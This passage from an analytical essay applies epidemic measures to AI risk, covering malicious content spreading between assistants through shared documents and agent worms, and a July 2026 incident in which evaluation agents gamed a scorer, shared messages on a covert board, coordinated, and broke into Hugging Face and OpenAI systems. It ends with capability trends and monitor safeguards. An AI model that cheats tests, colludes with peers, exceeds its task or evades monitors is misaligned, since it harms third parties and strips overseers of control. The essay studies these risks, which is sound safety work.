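*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes much closer to an observed epidemic. Each simulated assistant served one user and could not message the others, but the users exchanged documents, which carried malicious content from one assistant's memory to another's. The largest simulations had 30 assistants and lasted up to 60 time steps. There were three of these simulations for each of four models, and each started with three infected documents. By the end, the content had reached 60–100% of the assistants.

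The researchers traced each assistant's infection to the infected document it had read most recently, and counted how many others each assistant had infected. As in the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, an average over all infected assistants would have been of little use, so they calculated R separately for assistants infected in the first 15 steps, when most of the others were still clean.

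| Model | R, steps 0–15 | R, steps 16–30 | Dispersion k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Early R was above 1 for every model and 1.66 overall. These estimates are based on only 19 to 30 early infections per model. One Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early R would fall from 2.12 to about 1.4.

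That assistant is an extreme case of superspreading, in which a few cases cause most of the others. Across all the large simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. The three biggest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its simulation. The dispersion k in the table measures this unevenness, and a value below 1 means most cases infect few or none while a few infect many. Estimates for COVID-19 and SARS range from about 0.1 to 0.6. Kimi's 0.37 is within that range and DeepSeek's 0.62 is at its upper edge. GPT-5.6 Luna had no superspreaders.

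Superspreading makes the early course of an outbreak depend heavily on chance. Suppose that the overall figures, an R of 1.66 and a k of 0.79, held in a very large population. About 64% of single introductions would then die out by chance, compared with about 33% if every case were equally infectious. The rest would grow quickly. An investigator who found a handful of cases could not easily tell whether the outbreak would die out or grow, and a delay estimate based on those few cases would be unreliable even if growth later became exponential.

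The attack in these simulations also depended on an outside service that the attacker kept running. In a weaker version without that service, assistants that held the content in memory left it out of 32% of the documents they wrote at the first step of a chain, and out of about 65% at the second and third. So the measured R is for an attack with continuing support from a service that defenders could cut off.

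### Why infections grew in a straight line

The number of infections in the simulations grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, even though R was well above 1. Growth would be exponential at that R in a textbook epidemic.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this mainly to a shortage of encounters. In smaller simulations, a clean assistant that read an infected document adopted its content 69–100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18–55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. The users' schedule fixed how many documents anyone read in a given step, so extra infected assistants could raise the share of readings that involved an infected document but not the total number of readings.

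Long-lived documents probably straightened the curve further. In one simulation, a single document directly infected 14 readers over 41 steps. Those infections count towards the R of the assistant that wrote the document, but they happened gradually, at a rate set by how often people opened it. This is close to common-source spread, like the cases from the contaminated well.

The simulations were also too small for much exponential growth. Starting from 3 cases, an R of 1.66 gives about 5 new cases in the next generation, then 8, then 14. That already adds up to 30, the entire population. R had fallen below 1 for every model by steps 16–30, as clean assistants ran out. (The later figures are somewhat too low, because assistants infected near the end had little time to infect others.)

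The delay argument gives wrong estimates for these simulations because infections grew linearly. The median generation time was 10 steps, so investigators who learned of infections 10 steps late would, under the argument, multiply the known number by 1.66, one generation's growth. Linear growth adds about 5 infections in that time, whatever the known number. With 5 known infections, the argument gives about 8, but the true number is about 10. With 20 known, it gives 33, which is more than the number of assistants in the simulation, while the true number is about 25.

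R above 1 means that the first cases more than replace themselves. The delay argument holds only if later cases also do so, at the same rate, throughout the detection lag. In these simulations, that could not have been true for more than about three generations. Nobody could convert the results into a doubling time in days, because a time step has no fixed length in hours. The generation time mostly reflected how often the schedule gave an assistant something to do.

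### Much larger values, and where they come from

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports an R0 of 21 to 32 for an attack that spreads through OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents. At face value, the attack is more than ten times as infectious as the content in the document-sharing simulations.

Zhang and colleagues measured the attack's success rate. Over 2,250 trials on five models, the attack took hold and was ready to spread in 40% of attempts on the most resistant model and 84% on the least resistant. To calculate R0 from these rates, they assumed that every infected agent meets 5 others per cycle of interaction and that people clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. With 5 contacts per cycle, each infected agent causes 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle. R0 is so large because the assumed cleanup rate lets an average infection last 20 cycles.

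The same measured success rates can imply an outbreak that persists or one that dies out, depending on the assumed cleanup and contact rates. If people clean up half of the infected agents per cycle, R0 falls to between 1.6 and 2.4. If each agent also meets only one other per cycle, R0 falls to between 0.5 and 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. Zhang and colleagues point out that, at a 50% cleanup rate, 37–58% of agents would still be infected in the long run. That is a reasonable warning about cleanup as a defence, but it also assumes that each agent meets 5 others per cycle.

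In the document-sharing simulations, too, R depended on how long infections lasted. Assistants did not measurably forget the malicious content over 15 steps, and nobody cleaned their memories, so they stayed infectious until the simulation ended. In a real company, R would depend heavily on how soon somebody noticed the infection.

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) examines 370,737 posts from the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social network whose users are all AI agents. It tracks how mentions of 47 capabilities, from ordinary programming tools to hacking techniques, appeared across the network's communities. It reports R0 values of 1.26 to 3.53 and a doubling time of 11.5 to 13 hours.

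These figures are weak evidence. They count mentions of a capability, and an agent that mentions hacking may be unable or unwilling to do it. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated R0 as 1 / (1 − f), where f is the share of agents that had mentioned a given capability by the end. As they acknowledge, this formula gives a value above 1 whenever any agent mentions the capability. The values also fall to between 1.09 and 1.39 if f is calculated as a share of all 46,872 agents in the data, instead of the 18,350 that mentioned at least one capability.

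The doubling time also may not measure contagion. Moltbook had only just opened, so mentions would have multiplied as agents joined, even if none of them influenced another. To test for contagion, Zerhoudi and colleagues shuffled the times of the posts and checked whether the real sequence differed from the shuffled ones. It did for harmless capabilities and for those with both good and bad uses, but for the risky ones, which matter most here, the timing was entirely consistent with chance. The growth also could not have lasted, because doubling every 12 hours for 12 days would have turned a single mention into almost 17 million.

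### The network matters as much as the plan

Wu and colleagues measured something close to adoption but not contact. Russo (2026) studied errors in computer code in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, and roughly measured contact but not adoption. He looked at 33,105 changes that AI agents had proposed to 2,731 public software projects. His model links two changes if they were open at the same time and modified the same file. An error in one can then spread to the other, and if it does, fixing the first change no longer removes the error from the project.

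In Russo's formula, R is the probability that an error crosses a link, multiplied by the average number of further links open to it after crossing one. The second number can be far higher than the average number of links per change, because heavily linked changes are at the end of many links. Across the whole data set, a randomly chosen change had about 2.6 links, but a change reached by following a link had about 108 further links. Widely read assistants became superspreaders in much the same way, and an analyst who used the average number of contacts would badly underestimate the risk.

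The thresholds vary widely between projects. Russo could calculate one for 472 projects, where an error would typically have to cross 56% of links to keep spreading. In the most heavily linked project, 0.35% would be enough. The thirteen projects with thresholds below 5% contained 42.5% of all the changes.

The study shows that the same kind of error, with the same chance of crossing a link, could die out immediately in one project and spread through another. It does not show that any project is above its threshold, because nobody has measured how often errors cross a link. The threshold calculation also treats links as randomly arranged and leaves out the order in which changes were open.

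Russo also distinguishes errors that reproduce from errors that share a cause. If ten changes fail because they all rely on one broken file, repairing the file fixes all ten. A change can pass the error on only if it has absorbed the error into its own content. Similarly, a hundred agents that misbehave because they all received the same bad instructions have an R of zero.

### One strain in one network

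How far an idea spreads between agents can depend as much on the idea as on the network. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how ideas spread in a team of six agents sharing a coding project. One harmful idea spread among agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model, but not among those built on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. One of those Claude models, Haiku 4.5, did adopt harmless ideas in the same kind of team. When the first infected agent could talk to only one colleague, the idea usually spread no further than that colleague. A brief warning in the agents' standing instructions made them almost completely immune.

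In the document-sharing experiments, dangerous content spread less readily. With goals that would breach security, the share of chains that reached a fourth assistant fell from 24% to 8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 44% to 11% for Kimi-K2.6. These results fit Papadopoulos and colleagues' description of the risk as "real but currently limited", though attackers can keep adjusting a strain until it spreads better.

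An R for agents therefore describes one strain in one network, with the defences that network had at the time. AI has no single R, just as infectious disease in general has none. Epidemiologists can apply an R from one city to another with modest corrections, because human bodies and habits are broadly similar. Agent networks differ much more, and an operator can change a model, a default setting or a warning for every agent in a day.

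That last fact also limits how well the number of infected agents measures loss of control. If an operator can stop an outbreak by adding a sentence to the agents' instructions, she hasn't lost control of them, however many are infected. Clearing the agents' memories may not be enough, because infected documents stay in circulation and can infect them again. An outbreak that persisted after the operator had warned the agents, cleared their memories and removed the documents would be a partial loss of control, even if it involved only a few dozen agents.

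## The message board behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face lets researchers look for a growth rate in a real outbreak rather than a simulated one, because investigators could date much of what the agents wrote, read and did.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. An estimated 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the way the instructions required. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. Hundreds of agents used this message board to work on cheating together. They eventually broke into Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how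 the scorer worked.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed these events from about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the board. They did the investigation for METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
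| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| Six hours later | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on those servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop running at the same time |
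| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Graphs by Wijk and colleagues show the number of active agents climbing on 10 and 11 July and dropping early on 12 July. Messages per hour peaked on 11 July. That day, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

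### Looking for a doubling time

In the first three hours, the number of agents that had posted on the board rose from 1 to 53, a doubling time of about 31 minutes. At that rate, about 2,800 agents would have posted by the end of the sixth hour, but only 76 had. The doubling time over the second three hours was 5.8 hours. At that rate, the count would have reached about 76 million by the end of 13 July, but it was about 1,200. The average doubling time from the sixth hour to the end of 13 July was 29 hours, more than 50 times the first estimate.

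Much of the later growth came from further batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. Many of these agents found the board, and they might have done so regardless of how many others were already using it.

The drop on 12 July had little to do with contagion either. Many agents from two batches with different start times stopped at the same moment, and the investigators don't know why. They suspect that an outside process killed the agents, partly because they saw no agents discussing a shared time when their budgets would run out. The eleven agents that an AI classifier identified as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early that day. The counts fell because agents stopped running, but someone who saw only the counts might conclude that R had fallen below 1, as if the agents were recovering or had run out of others to infect.

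The agents' activity logs, recovered by Hugging Face, give a second curve that is no steadier than the first. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the daily totals as 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. Activity rose almost sevenfold from 10 to 11 July. Had it risen at the same rate for another day, there would have been about 52,000 actions on 12 July, thirteen times the actual number.

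The rush to join on 11 July looks most like an epidemic, but it was too short to settle into a steady growth rate, even if the attack spread purely by contagion. A rise from 20% to 90% is only a little over two doublings, and after that almost nobody on the board was left to join.

### One board, many readers

The board worked mostly like the contaminated well, as a common source rather than a chain of infections. Every agent that found it could read the same posts, so an agent's exposure depended mainly on when it arrived and what had been posted by then. Once one agent had posted a working way into Hugging Face, further copies of the post exposed few additional agents, because most could already read the original.

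This makes it unclear who infected whom. Suppose that 500 agents read a post and 450 of them act on it. We could say that the post's author infected all 450, in which case the other agents infected almost nobody because few were left to persuade. Or we could say that the board infected them, in which case no agent infected any other. The events are the same either way, so R depends on which way we count, and we can't determine that from the records.

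The agents also had much in common before they read the message board. About 95% of those in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and nearly all had ExploitGym tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, at a time when agents were already using an earlier board. In May, an agent in a training run had used a leaked Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, because it reasoned that the file might have come from there. So some of the agents in July might have tried Hugging Face without encouragement.

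We can estimate the share of exposed agents that joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. Over 90% of them, at least 480, joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. This is a better measure than dividing the 700 attackers by all 1,200 agents on the board, which gives 58%. Some of the 1,200 could have stopped before the attack or arrived after it had died down.

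The 90% is like the figure food poisoning investigators get when they count how many of the people who ate a dish fell ill. They also count how many fell ill without eating it. Nobody can work out that second figure here, because OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the board, which leaves out the tens of thousands of agents that never found it.

The 90% is also not the same as q, the probability in Wu and colleagues' model that a session adopts a plan it receives. The 533 agents had hours to read many posts, so their chance of joining after any single post may have been far lower.

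### The case for contagion

A common source can still produce exponential growth if the cases keep adding to it. Cholera patients contaminate the water that others drink, so an outbreak can grow even if nobody catches it directly from another person. The agents likewise wrote to the board as well as reading it, and a larger group could search for more weaknesses and share more of what it found.

The attack grew out of a request on the morning of 9 July, when the agent that had started the board asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. Another agent probably passed the job to the one that found them a day later. That agent then found a way into the servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in.

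Agents also recruited and directed each other. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts of the work. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. During the attack, other coordinators assigned agents to particular parts of it. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

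But only a minority of agents seem to have joined because others personally recruited them. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour, around 08:00 to 09:00 on 11 July. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 25 had a direct assignment or division of labour among their reasons and 21 had a wish to help peers. The categories overlap, nobody checked them closely, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Still, the pattern fits agents responding to an opportunity advertised to everyone on the board better than it fits a chain of persuasion.

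Smaller habits also spread on the board. The investigators published when each agent adopted one of them, signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them. An agent began doing this on the morning of 13 July, after a case of mistaken identity, and at least one agent copied the idea after seeing another's post. In successive half-hours from 07:30, the number of agents that posted their first signing key was 5, 3, 6, 3 and 2. These counts show no sign of acceleration, but 19 agents provide only thin evidence.

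Similar behaviour can also appear without imitation. Two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Later, an agent looked at another's mailbox and copied it within minutes. A count of mailboxes over time would include both invented and copied ones.

The data needed to tell whether agents infected each other or responded to a common source probably exist. Wijk and colleagues matched many messages to the agents that wrote them and the agents that read and reacted to them. An analyst could use those records to work out when each agent first read about the attack, when it joined, and which attackers' messages it had read before joining. If agents were infecting each other, then among those that had already seen the main announcement, the ones that had read messages from more attackers should have been more likely to join in the next hour. If the board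 was only a common source, the number of attackers they had heard from should have made no difference. The analyst would have to allow for how active each agent was, since busy agents both read more and do more. The timing is mostly precise enough, with a median error of 12 seconds in tests, although a few estimates were off by hours.

An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could let some agents read the board but hide any messages addressed to them individually, and see whether fewer joined. They can't do this with the main model, because OpenAI has blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

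### How far to trust the counts

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to events up to 13 July and could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that its analysis was often unreliable and too often adopted the attackers' point of view. They say they might not have noticed if the model had deceived them.

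The totals are still probably close to right. The investigators traced 100 random messages from the board and identified which agent was responsible for each of 99. The times of the main events also broadly agree with OpenAI's own account. Finer judgements, such as which agents counted as participants and why they joined, are less reliable, and any estimate of R would depend on them.

### What the delay hid

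Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, two days after they first got into its servers, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity in its own systems, and on 20 July it connected that activity to the breach. Its detection lag was therefore nine days from the first break-in.

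The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI made the connection. By the delay argument, the number of attackers would instead have kept growing throughout the nine-day lag. Even at the slowest rate calculated above, doubling every 29 hours, it would have multiplied by about 180, from 700 on 11 July to about 125,000.

The delay still did damage, because agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. So agents' access grew unnoticed during the delay, and a count of attackers would not have shown this increase.

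The number of agents had been a poor guide to their access during the attack on Hugging Face too. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Their numbers collapsed at about 01:30 on 12 July, but Hugging Face was still losing control of its systems. The remaining agents downloaded private files later that day and altered a private code repository the next day.

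It is also unclear when the lag began. Agents had been leaving each other notes since 12 May, 69 days before OpenAI traced the attack. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the software store. An alert the next day led OpenAI's responders to an earlier message board, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After the store broke down in early July, OpenAI replaced it, and testing resumed on 7 July. The new board appeared the following day. Correcting for out-of-date figures would not have helped in June, because OpenAI's responders found the earlier board within a day but didn't realise how much it mattered.

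## Trends in AI capability

None of the populations described so far (rogue copies, infected assistants and attackers on the message board) grew at a steady rate for long. AI capability, by contrast, has grown fairly steadily for years, so people use it in the delay argument more often than any other quantity. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

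### How METR builds the measure

METR starts with more than a hundred software tasks, which it gives to skilled people first. The length of a task is the average time taken by those who succeed, or an estimate if nobody does. METR then runs each model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve gives the chance p that the model completes a task of length t:

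p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and k measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures imply a k of about 0.58, which would put the 95% horizon at about two minutes.

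Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. His objection is a good reason not to rely on a model for tasks as long as its 50% horizon, but it matters less for measuring growth. If k stays the same from one model to the next, the horizons for all success rates double at the same pace, and Marcus himself notes that the 80% chart has the same general shape.

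The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that a computer can score all of them, that none involves other agents, and that very few penalize mistakes. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the chart with data on real work inside AI companies. In that data, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, but this is harder to establish because researchers probably give better models harder work, which would hold down the success rate.

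### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons doubled every 7 months for models released since 2019, and possibly every 4 months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) changed its set of tasks and recalculated the trend since 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites a later figure of 4.2 months.

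| Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 1.8 times |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 3.2 times |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 4.1 times |
| Since late 2024, later readings | about 4 months | 2.8 times |

The drop from 109 to 89 days came from revised estimates, not from any change in the models. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

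Estimates for the newest models are the least certain. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a wider gap than the eightfold growth that a four-month doubling time would produce in a year. METR warned in May 2026 on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

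METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

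The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reran METR's calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error by a constant factor does not change the growth rate, just as missing a constant share of infections does not change an epidemic's measured growth rate, but an error that grows with task length would. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the true horizon is growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

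### What six months can hide

Suppose the public learns what a model can do six months after its developer has the model. If horizons double every four months, the best actual horizon would be 2^(6/4), or 2.8, times the best publicly known one. If they double every 89 days, it would be about 4 times as long. With a best publicly known horizon of 12 hours, the best actual one would be about 34 hours in the first case and 50 in the second.

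Gaps of nearly this length do occur. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covered three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the first finished training in July, three to four months earlier. All three were better than any model the public had seen, according to Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

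The same investigation showed a weakness in the delay argument. METR found that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the scores of the public models alone. The acceleration became clear only when METR included the internal models. The delay had therefore hidden a change in the growth rate as well as the growth itself, and projecting the old rate across the gap would have underestimated the internal models' capability.

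The size of the speed-up is unclear. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included all developers' models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reports that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted the data quite well. If the old rate meant a doubling every four months and the time horizon sped up in step with the index, six months of unseen growth at 1.9 times the old rate would multiply the time horizon by 7. The factor would be 3 at the bottom of METR's range and 20 at the top.

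All of these factors apply to task length. A hidden factor of 2.8 doesn't mean that people have lost 2.8 times as much control, or even that models succeed 2.8 times as often. On the curve for Opus 4.5, multiplying the horizon by 2.8 would raise the success rate on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to about 65%.

### A straight line on another scale

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has "advanced linearly by 14 points per year" since September 2024. An estimate that starts in April 2024 gives about 15 points per year.

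Over roughly the same period, METR's time horizon grew exponentially. The two results are compatible because, according to Naam, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. This conversion is rough. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used it to predict an 80% horizon of about 6 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but the version of METR's chart that Naam reproduces shows 4 hours.

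A six-month delay hides about 7 points on the index, however high the score. We can't express those points as a meaningful percentage, because the index's zero point is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale.

Nobody has shown that completing a two-hour task takes twice as much capability as completing a one-hour task, so growth that is exponential in hours need not be exponential in capability. One could argue that the exponential growth is the true picture and the index is its logarithm. Naam says that the index is designed to reflect exponential growth, and human working time has a real zero and a familiar unit, which index points lack, but neither point shows how capability scales with hours.

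METR has proposed another scale, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget up to which an AI achieves an improvement more cheaply than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test, on speeding up the training of a small language model, in which the values ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress but the later GPT-5.5 did, and growth that starts from zero has no doubling time.

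Infections can also be plotted on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth becomes a straight line. But the harm and the number of new cases still depend on the count itself, not its logarithm, because each patient needs a bed and can infect others. There is no comparable reason to prefer one scale for capability, since two models with one-hour time horizons don't add up to a model with a two-hour horizon.

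Whether progress seems to be speeding up, and by how much, depends on the scale used. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on its own index, but a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Mythos Preview looked like a leap on METR's chart but, as Marcus notes, was close to the trend on Epoch's. When Epoch AI fitted various curves to several measures, more than one curve fitted each measure well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

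### Capability is not a case count

Capability affects how fast loss of control could grow, but even an agreed scale of capability would not measure how much control has been lost. Similarly, a pathogen's properties affect how fast a disease could spread but don't determine how many people have it, and a highly infectious virus causes no cases while it is sealed in a freezer. METR's own assessment of AI companies, reposted by Backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, divides the risk into means, motive and opportunity, and a time horizon measures part of the means.

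Capability and loss of control can also change at different times. The time horizon, doubling every seven months, grew about a thousandfold between 2019 and 2025 without any known full loss of control. In July 2026, Hugging Face lost control of many of its systems within days to agents that nearly all ran on the same model. The model's capability made the attack possible, but its time horizon would not have changed during the attack.

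### Could the margin over safeguards be the variable?

Capability trends can help us study loss of control without measuring it directly, as long as we can compare them with what safeguards can handle. Let C be the longest harmful task that AI agents can complete and S the longest that safeguards reliably stop. Suppose that C doubles every 4 months and S every 12. The ratio S/C then halves every 6 months. If it starts at 8, it reaches 1 after 18 months, and from then on agents can complete harmful tasks that safeguards don't reliably stop.

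This would bring back the delay argument, because people relying on measurements six months out of date would think they had twice their actual margin. It would also avoid part of the unit problem, because C overtakes S on the same day whether we measure both in hours or in index points.

Cybersecurity is a good test because AISI has tracked the length of hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 AISI's estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. If safeguards stood still, an eightfold margin would last 24 months at the first rate and 14 at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they represent a new, faster one. Unless safeguards kept up, the margin was therefore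 shrinking, but at an unknown rate.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks after getting initial access. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports AISI's observation that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. In later tests that Help Net Security describes, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

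These results suggest that a margin could disappear with little warning. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete the whole attack only 3% of the time. At 98.4% per step, it would succeed 60% of the time. A modest improvement in skill can therefore turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works. Such an improvement doesn't require a new model. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) notes that a later checkpoint, or saved state, of Mythos Preview completed the industrial attack after an earlier one had failed.

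We still can't infer the real-world margin from the ranges, because their defences don't improve in response to better attackers. Real defenders can use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses, and we would need to know how quickly they do so.

### Measuring the safeguards

Researchers have begun to measure one safeguard, the use of AI models to monitor other models. METR (2026) describes an experiment in which one model worked on a task while another checked whether it was secretly pursuing a second task. METR measured how detection depended on the relative strength of the two models. According to its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR aims to find scaling laws for monitors, which would predict how well they work as models improve.

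If the strength of monitors relative to agents matters most, rapid progress need not shrink the margin. A company that upgraded its monitors as fast as its agents would keep roughly the same level of detection, even if the agents' time horizon doubled every four months. But the margin would shrink if the company kept cheaper, weaker monitors, or if its monitors came to side with the agents, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did when it analysed the July transcripts.

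To estimate how fast safeguards improve, researchers would have to measure them in the same units as capability. They could, for instance, find the length of harmful task at which agents evade the safeguards in 1% of attempts, and repeat the test for each new generation of agents and monitors. The tests would have to cover the safeguards companies actually use and include agents that try hard to evade them. An alert should count as a success only if somebody stops the agent in time, which nobody at OpenAI did after the June alert.

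AISI is well placed to help track safeguards. The UK government (2025) lists them among the trends it follows, and in May 2026 AISI published a report on how robust oversight is to advances in capability. But no chart of safeguards comparable to METR's chart of time horizons seems to be public yet. Even a good one could quickly go out of date, because a company can switch off a monitor or give its agents access to a new system in far less time than a time horizon takes to double.

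## The feedback loop in AI research

AI capability can rise steeply without driving its own growth, just as cases from a contaminated well can rise without patients infecting each other. It would drive its own growth if AI systems did enough of the research that produces their successors. AI companies already use their models for this work, so there is some feedback. People disagree about whether it is strong enough to keep progress accelerating if the companies stopped adding researchers and computers.

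The idea of a threshold for such feedback goes back to 1950, when Alan Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering the pile causes a disturbance that dies away unless the pile is above critical size, in which case it grows because each fission causes more than one other on average. Turing thought most human minds were below critical size, since an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and he asked whether a machine could be above it. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, disputes that certainty, because intelligence might grow only slightly faster than linearly if machine design has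 diminishing returns like those in chess.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the returns on reinvested intelligence as the key issue. His essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* illustrates the point with bonds. Someone who invests half of any extra money in bonds has a strong feedback loop, because the interest buys more bonds, while someone who invests 0.1% also has a loop but would take a long time to notice it.

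### From feedback to acceleration

The simplest model of the loop is

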